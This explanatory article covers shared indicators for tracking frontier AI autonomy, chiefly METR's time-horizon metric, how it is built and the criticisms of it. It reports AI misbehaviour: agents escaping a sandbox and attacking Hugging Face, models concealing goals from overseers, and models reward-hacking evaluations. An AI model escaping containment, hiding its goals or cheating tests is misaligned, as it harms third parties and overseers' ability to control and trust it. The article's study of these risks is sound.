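# Shared tracking of frontier AI progress toward dangerous autonomy

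## What is being tracked and why common indicators were proposed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and each company tests its own models. Shared tracking is an attempt to add public measurements that apply to all of these companies and show how close frontier models have come to acting, or doing AI research, beyond effective human control. Nonprofit groups produce many of the measurements, and the companies publish some themselves. Some indicators are test scores, while others measure the computing power behind a model or the hours that AI systems work inside a company.

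### Dangerous autonomy

Dangerous autonomy is an AI system's ability to do long, consequential work without human direction, to a degree that could defeat oversight or greatly speed up AI development. The term covers both sustained independent action and the automation of AI research, which raise slightly different concerns.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, explained the concern about autonomy in its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), submitted to the US government. Once a system can finish tasks unsupervised, organisations have strong incentives to save money and time by removing people from the process. People may then lose their part in important decisions even if the system's goals are harmless. If its goals are harmful, whether through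 a training error or someone's intent, it could do damage faster than was previously possible. A sufficiently capable system might also detect that its goals conflict with those of its overseers, conceal the conflict and work around them. METR considered this last possibility plausible because developers shape their models by inexact methods and mostly check outward behaviour, so they could miss a concealed goal.

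Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' or society's intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, grades cases by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). A 2026 incident illustrates the lower part of that scale. Business Standard reported that AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days and eventually involved hundreds of agents.

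The other component, AI research automation, is the share of the work of building new AI models that AI systems do themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces AI systems, the improved systems are better at making further improvements, and the pace rises with each round. The end point would be a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers it possible that the rare faults of today's models would compound across generations, becoming more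 frequent and less well understood until people lost control. METR's submission adds that a state or criminal group that stole an automated AI researcher could quickly build specialised systems for doing harm, and more careful developers would have to rush decisions to keep up.

Automation could also improve oversight, and the net effect is uncertain. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Automated researchers widen the gap by producing more code and more decisions per day than people can review. The gap widens further if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. However, agents leave extensive logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that no human employee would accept. Researchers freed from routine coding could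 spend the time either checking work or making models more capable. Shortages of computing power may also prevent a large acceleration in AI research. Chan and colleagues conclude that companies and outside groups should start collecting data, since existing tests provide little evidence about which of these effects is larger.

### Agents, benchmarks and human baselines

An AI agent is a model connected to software, called a scaffold, that lets it run programs or edit files, inspect the results and choose its next step. The scaffold supplies the agent's tools and standing instructions, so the same model can perform well in one scaffold and badly in another.

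A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. SWE-bench, one of the best known, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and asks for a code change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Evaluators can compare models by the percentage of bugs each one fixes. To compare a model with people, they also need a human baseline, which is the time or score that skilled people achieve on the same tasks. METR gave the tasks in its AI research engineering benchmark to human experts, so it could report in March 2025 that AI systems matched the experts' 37th percentile. Baselines are expensive for long tasks. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would require 3,200 hours of specialist work.

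A benchmark is saturated when models solve so much of it that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Anthropic, models went from low single-digit scores on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published results from the original code and data, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Benchmarks often saturate below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. A saturated benchmark still shows that a model can do the tasks it contains, but not how much more the model can do, which matters more for tracking dangerous abilities.

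### Why company results are hard to compare

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that lists the risks the company tests for and the actions it will take when a model reaches a given level of ability. These levels, called capability thresholds, require further safeguards or other actions. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical".

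The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the methods they use. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, the date of METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) listed the automation of AI research as a risk, in varying terms. Naver and xAI listed loss of control, and Meta and G42 listed neither. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmark scores, while Microsoft defines its thresholds qualitatively. Two companies can therefore both report that a model is below the level of concern but mean different things.

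Companies can get different results on a benchmark of the same name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, traced the causes through each step of running a test. Simple question-and-answer tests were fairly robust. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, different instructions and settings moved one model's average between 74% and 80%, a spread no larger than chance would produce. Tests of agents were far more sensitive. On SWE-bench Verified, a selected version of SWE-bench, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Companies also sometimes run only part of a test. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. The computer an agent works on can also affect the score. Engineers at Anthropic found that a strict memory limit can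 shut down an agent's workspace during a momentary spike in memory use, failing an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

Companies also choose what to publish, and the evidence that bears most directly on dangerous autonomy is often private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, noted that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of that evidence, but other readers have to rely on METR's judgement or Anthropic's. The evidence on published scores is fairly reassuring, though it comes from a check of only one public benchmark. When Epoch AI repeated GPQA tests on models released between 2023 and 2025, most developers' own scores agreed closely with the independent results,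 and systematic exaggeration was rare.

Unreleased models make the problem worse. Unless a company gives them access, outsiders cannot test models that it uses internally but has not released to the public. These internal models are also the most likely to be doing AI research, because companies use their newest systems on their own code first. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered a single month.

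### From separate tests to common indicators

Independent evaluation of frontier models began to take shape around 2022, when Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the team that became METR. According to Business Standard, the team grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. METR proposed safety frameworks that same year, and the first such company policy appeared in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Evaluators then began to look beyond individual models and companies. By late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed among its aims the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry.

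Common indicators were proposed partly because AI developers compete with one another. In its 2025 submission, METR argued that developers cannot, on their own, coordinate to create measurement standards and make sure that everyone follows them. It asked the US government to have its standards agency, NIST, lead the work, and noted that Google DeepMind concedes in its own framework that one company's precautions protect society only if other companies take similar ones. Indicators could also provide early warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases, which would give people who watch the right signs a chance to intervene. Indicators would help much less if it came suddenly.

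Some companies have come to support the idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, calls for "shared standards of measurement" and says the law should require OpenAI and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Two months earlier, according to Fortune (2026), an open letter had asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI development, arguing that the world does not yet have them.

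### Four kinds of indicator, three questions

The indicators now in use or under discussion measure four different things.

- What models can do. The most widely cited example is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated rate of success.
- What goes into models. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual example. Outsiders can often estimate it without the company's help, but it gives only an indirect idea of what the finished model can do.
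- How research inside companies is changing. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as fast as such figures do.
- How companies behave. Scorecards, for instance, grade companies on their safety practices.

Any one kind of measurement can easily mislead on its own. For example, agents may pass every research test but do little real research because the company has not integrated them into its work or does not trust them with it. For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting their fourteen proposed metrics together. They suggest that a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be more alarming if defects in AI-generated research were also rising.

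The first of three questions that apply to every indicator is who maintains it. A company knows its own models best but has a commercial interest in how the results look. An outside group has less at stake but needs staff, money and access. METR had about 35 employees when Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR also acknowledges that the companies it assesses have given it model access and free usage for its work.

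How trustworthy the number is depends on whether outsiders can reproduce it, how large its margin of error is, and whether the test is hard enough to measure models better than the current best.

A measurement can most directly influence what a company does when a safety framework ties it to a decision. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set conditions for holding back a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting its development.

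## METR's time horizon: how the measure is made

Ordinary benchmarks are poor at showing progress over many years, because most contain tasks of roughly equal difficulty and models soon score near the maximum. METR's time horizon grades tasks by how long they take people, which puts models from different years on a single scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. The chart of these figures became well known outside the field. A New York Times profile of METR, which The Indian Express carried in April 2026, described researchers and Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tapering off.

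METR grades a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper, explained this choice in a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The usual way to show that one model is smarter than another is to find problems that fewer people can solve. But by 2025, models could answer doctoral-level science questions and still fail at everyday jobs with many steps. METR wanted to measure something closer to agency rather than expertise, and Rein loosely described agency as the number of actions a task requires. Filan objected that time may hide real differences in difficulty. People who can solve a simple differential equation may need no longer than people multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that other benchmarks already cover expertise. A long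 time horizon is therefore better evidence that a model can sustain a piece of work than of how much it knows.

### The tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which METR created to cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026), a study that reused part of HCAST, reports that the full set has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each, such as repairing a language model whose internal word representations are out of order. The third collection, Software Atomic Actions, has 66 single-step tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote them because HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute, which is too long for early models such as GPT-2. The examples below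 come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
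| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips |

Each task has written instructions, a scoring program and any starting files it needs. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models cannot train on them. A task also has to be a single piece of work that people could not easily divide among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each fix reveals the next problem.

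The focus on software is partly deliberate. Rein said that METR worries most about AI systems speeding up AI research, which depends heavily on programming and machine learning skills. Software is also much easier to score automatically than, say, fiction. He conceded that developers train their models heavily in these areas, so the results may overstate what the models can do elsewhere.

### Timing the experts

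METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the HCAST tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience and work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, generally with the same instructions. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing a task and for doing it faster than others. The 2025 paper uses data from more than 800 attempts across the three collections, totalling 2,529 hours. Rein estimated that timing the HCAST tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said that creating them cost more.

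METR handled the other two collections differently. On RE-Bench, the experts had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds of overhead, which would badly distort the measured time for a two-second task.

The recorded length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others, and a single slow attempt can dominate an ordinary average. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that using the ordinary average would have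 raised the averages by about 25%. METR uses estimates for tasks without a usable time, of which the original study had 21, all from HCAST.

Leaving out failed attempts is more debatable. METR did so because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Some lacked experience with a particular tool, some got bored, and the payment scheme gave people a reason to abandon a hard task for a more promising one. However, if only the fastest people finish a difficult task, its recorded time will be too short, which would make models look less capable than they are. Kwa and colleagues expected this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. When they applied the time-horizon calculation to the experts, who were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task, the horizon was only about an hour and a half. They considered that figure artificially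 low, given why people failed, but it shows how much the result depends on the treatment of failures.

### Running the models

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where staff choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability, and then runs it on the larger test set. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent gets six independent runs at each task, compared with eight in the 2025 paper. Each run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In September 2025, Rein put the token limit at about 8 million and estimated that even a long run cost at most a tenth as much as hiring a suitable expert.

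METR counts every run as either a success or a failure, with no partial credit. Some tasks produce a graded score, which METR converts using a threshold based on human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target that the experts also had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

METR then checks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring to pass a task without doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but broken infrastructure and faulty tasks often force restarts. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks per model.

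### From results to a time horizon

METR now has a record of the model's successes and failures on tasks of known human length. Success rates fall fairly regularly as tasks get longer. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success rates. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's record:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

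Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero and *p* is σ(0), or one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's record.

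Similar tasks get less weight in the fit, so that a long series of crossword puzzles does not dominate the result. Each task in a family of *n* tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

METR adapted its method from item response theory, a set of techniques for estimating people's ability from their test answers. Item response theory normally estimates the difficulty of each question from those answers too, but METR bases difficulty on how long each task takes humans. As a result, one model's horizon does not depend on how other models performed, and it is measured in minutes instead of abstract points.

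METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points give the slope of the curve in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance, or odds of four to one, has log-odds of 1.39. Getting from 289 minutes down to 27 takes about 3.4 halvings, so each halving of task length adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, which is the slope β when the logarithms of *h* and *t* are in base 2.

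The slope then gives a predicted success rate for a task of any length. One hour is 2.27 halvings below the 50% horizon, so the log-odds are 0.93 and the predicted success rate is about 72%. Eight hours is about three-quarters of a doubling above the horizon, so the log-odds are −0.30 and the predicted rate is about 43%. The curve is so flat that making the task eight times longer lowers predicted success by less than 30 percentage points. For the models in the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon was typically four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times as long.

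The Decoder concluded from this gap that Opus 4.5 was mainly better on longer tasks, since its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. But the 80% figure is weak evidence for this. According to METR's January note, the curve has only two adjustable values, so its top and bottom cannot move separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short tasks.

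The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might run a constant risk of a fatal error for each minute the task would take a human, which would produce a different curve. On that assumption, a model with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes instead of 27. Rein told Filan that METR had tried other curves and found that the logistic one fitted better, perhaps because the collection mixes tasks with different failure rates.

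A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks lasting from 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

To estimate the margin of error, METR repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. For Opus 4.5, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note advises against reading much into small differences between models, such as a new model scoring 10% above the previous best.

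### The March 2025 results

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) originally tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 on 170 tasks. The logarithm of each model's horizon, plotted against its release date, fell close to a straight line, which means the horizon grew exponentially. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. That is about 3.3-fold growth each year. GPT-2, the starting point in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon at the time, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The revised paper added OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days.

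The researchers trusted the growth rate more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a sample that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon but has little effect on the growth rate. The researchers also read samples of failed runs to find out what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an action that had already failed. The later OpenAI model o1 did so in only 2 of 32.

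METR then tested whether the trend depended on its choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified it again found exponential growth, with a much shorter doubling time of about 70 days. That figure is probably too short, because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for the easiest problems. This reduced the horizons of the weaker, older models and made the trend steeper.

As another check, the researchers scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 complicating features, such as a limited resource or a high risk of irreversible mistakes. After accounting for task length, each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the models' success rate. Models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. This is only partly reassuring, because no task scored above 8, and the researchers estimated that writing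 a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR extended the seven-month doubling trend and predicted that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. In the revised paper, METR noted that the faster growth seen in 2024 and 2025 would bring this forward to 2027 or even late 2026, though that faster trend was based on only seven frontier models.

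### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR expanded its task collection from 170 tasks to 228 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, many of which had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and relied on estimates for the rest. METR also moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The change made a relatively small difference to the results, though two of the five models compared scored significantly higher on the old system.

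METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures were within the earlier margins of error, but older models' horizons tended to fall and newer models' to rise, which made growth look faster. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold per year. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the one since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.

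The models had not changed, so the new pace came from the measurement. METR attributes it to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because METR had no rigid rule for selecting them. A change in the seven-month figure is therefore weak evidence of real acceleration unless the old and new figures come from the same tasks. The larger collection did make individual estimates more precise, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

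Horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The January figures for Opus 4.5 predate this change.

### What a time horizon does not mean

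A five-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, measured by how long it would take a person. It doesn't mean that a model can run unattended for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. A model could also run for days without accomplishing anything.

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and related research, so a five-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all jobs, or all intellectual work that takes a person up to five hours. A follow-up study, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), applied rougher versions of the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found broadly similar exponential growth but very different starting points. Horizons for visual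 computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, in part because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen. Most jobs also involve other people and unclear goals, while METR's tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring.

The human in the comparison is someone capable but new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a new employee or a freelance contractor. In a test by Kwa and colleagues using real problems from one of METR's own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon could therefore correspond to well under half an hour of work for someone who knows the codebase.

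Finally, an employer cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR's January note points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, and the current method cannot measure success rates that high. Estimating a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Doubling a model's horizon also does not necessarily double the work it takes over. The model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures could be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

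### METR as maintainer

METR, based in Berkeley, California, finished separating from the Alignment Research Center and took its present name in December 2023. By November 2026 it listed more than two dozen technical staff, plus operations and policy staff. It describes its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. This work includes the time horizon and assessments inside AI companies that draw on confidential information.

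Donations provide most of METR's money. Its first large grant, announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), funded joint work with the research institute RAND and came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Other supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

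METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of those companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

METR is still tied to AI companies by the free usage they give it, which Barnes listed among the organisation's conflicting incentives. If a company withdrew that usage, METR could pay to test the company's public models but not its unreleased ones.

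METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR can stand behind the estimate. It does not promise to measure every model. It usually prioritizes evaluations that will inform an assessment of autonomy risks, but it also measures some models out of curiosity or to answer a research question. Openly downloadable models are harder to measure because METR needs a hosting company that runs them correctly and keeps no record of its private tasks. When METR updated its results page in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were public but had no published horizon. METR also warned in that update that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its task collection had too few tasks hard enough for the newest models. A model's absence from the chart therefore doesn't show that it is weak, and the chart can lag behind the most capable systems, particularly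 those that companies use only internally.

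## METR's time horizon: how reliable it is now

By early 2026 the best models could complete many of METR's longest tasks, and its newest estimates became very uncertain. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. After METR corrected its fitting mistake in March, the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that this was still twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. He concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein also warned readers at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

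### Running out of hard tasks

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, but Opus 4.6 usually failed few of METR's tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, the collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures among the long tasks, the upper end of the fitted curve is poorly constrained, and a different result on one or two tasks can move the horizon by hours. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5 on the same collection.

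The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, where METR relied mostly on estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR had to build much longer ones.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with its notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Some commentators concluded that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that Mythos had exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success level, which he considered a low and arbitrary bar. He argued that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success. He added that real software engineering projects can last months or years.

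Marcus is right that METR can still learn something about reliability from its existing tasks. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, so it falls in a range where METR has more tasks. However, METR reads both figures off a single curve, so a poorly measured upper end can distort the 80% figure too. METR expects the same growth at higher success rates because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar so far.

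A horizon of 12 or 16 hours may also understate what agents can do when the goal is precisely specified. The METR researcher pointed to agents that had written imperfect versions of a web browser or a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. After seeing the February results, the researcher no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

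### Runs in which the model cheated

A different weakness appeared in June 2026, when METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of scoring them gave about 71 hours.

No way of scoring a run in which the model exploits the scoring program is clearly correct. The run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with something it hasn't demonstrated. Leaving out such runs can also mislead, because if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, many of its likely failures are left out too.

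The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings, or more than a year of progress at the rates METR measured in January. Which estimate is used also determines whether the model had passed the one-month mark of 167 working hours, which METR originally did not expect before late 2028. The two higher estimates are far beyond the longest task in the collection, which takes a person about 30 hours, so they depend on extending the curve into a range with no data.

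Earlier models cheated as well, but by mid-2026 the decision about those runs could matter more than everything else in the calculation.

### Unrealistic tasks and public solutions

Other critics object to the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that they are too artificial for the results to mean much outside the test. He cited a list of ways the tasks differ from real work, which Kwa and colleagues had published with the original results. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Resources are rarely limited, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thought there was a strong case for making this METR's main result.

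The best reply is that models improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so the lack of realism affects the level of the time horizon more than its trend. METR accepts that the level is too high, and in follow-up work it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Figures from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap between METR's measurements and performance on real work. OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that projections on METR's scale were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure at 80% success.

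Defenders of the time horizon also cite METR's follow-up study, which found similar growth in other domains. Replying to readers of Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin disputed that these results were independent evidence. He wrote that the people who labelled the tasks had guessed many of the human completion times in the other domains, and that the tasks were unrealistic in similar ways. He added that AI companies were training their models aggressively for all of those benchmarks. If the same errors affect every domain, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the time horizon is reliable.

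Witkin's other concern about the tasks was contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's answers during training. About 34% of all HCAST tasks, or 64 tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. He concluded that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carried some risk of contamination. He counted families, which differ in size, so the share of tasks could be higher or lower. A public solution also doesn't prove that a model memorised it. But if newer models remember more of what is public, contamination could inflate the growth rate of the time horizon as well as its level, and the reanalyses that support METR's trend do not rule this out.

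### Who set the human times

Witkin's most serious criticism is that the group whose working times define the scale is far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional networks. In all, 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, and the original time-horizon study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task.

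METR defines the horizon by the time a skilled professional would take, so it doesn't need a representative sample of all engineers. That answers part of the objection, but the small samples are still a problem, because one unusually slow or fast person can noticeably change an average of three people's times.

Witkin also found it bizarre that METR paid testers by the hour, at $50 to $100, which rewarded them for working slowly. METR's bonuses worked against this incentive. A tester who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all testers spent on it, and the fastest tester also received their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task averaging two hours, a tester earning $75 an hour would get $75 for completing it and another $150 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn $75 but could forfeit the $150. The incentive to work slowly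 was therefore strongest for testers who did not expect to be the fastest.

Slow testers would raise every model's horizon, as would a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI, but this wouldn't necessarily affect the trend. The doubling time changes only if the error is proportionally larger or smaller for long tasks than for short ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 29 November 2026) recalculated the horizons without treating the human task times as exact. It allowed for the small number of attempts per task, for failed attempts, and for tasks whose times were only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

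The horizons themselves were less stable. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, which moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, or around five months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time. An error of that size matters a great deal for judging what a particular model can do, but much less for forecasting several years ahead.

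METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than typical testers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data to do so.

### An uneven scale

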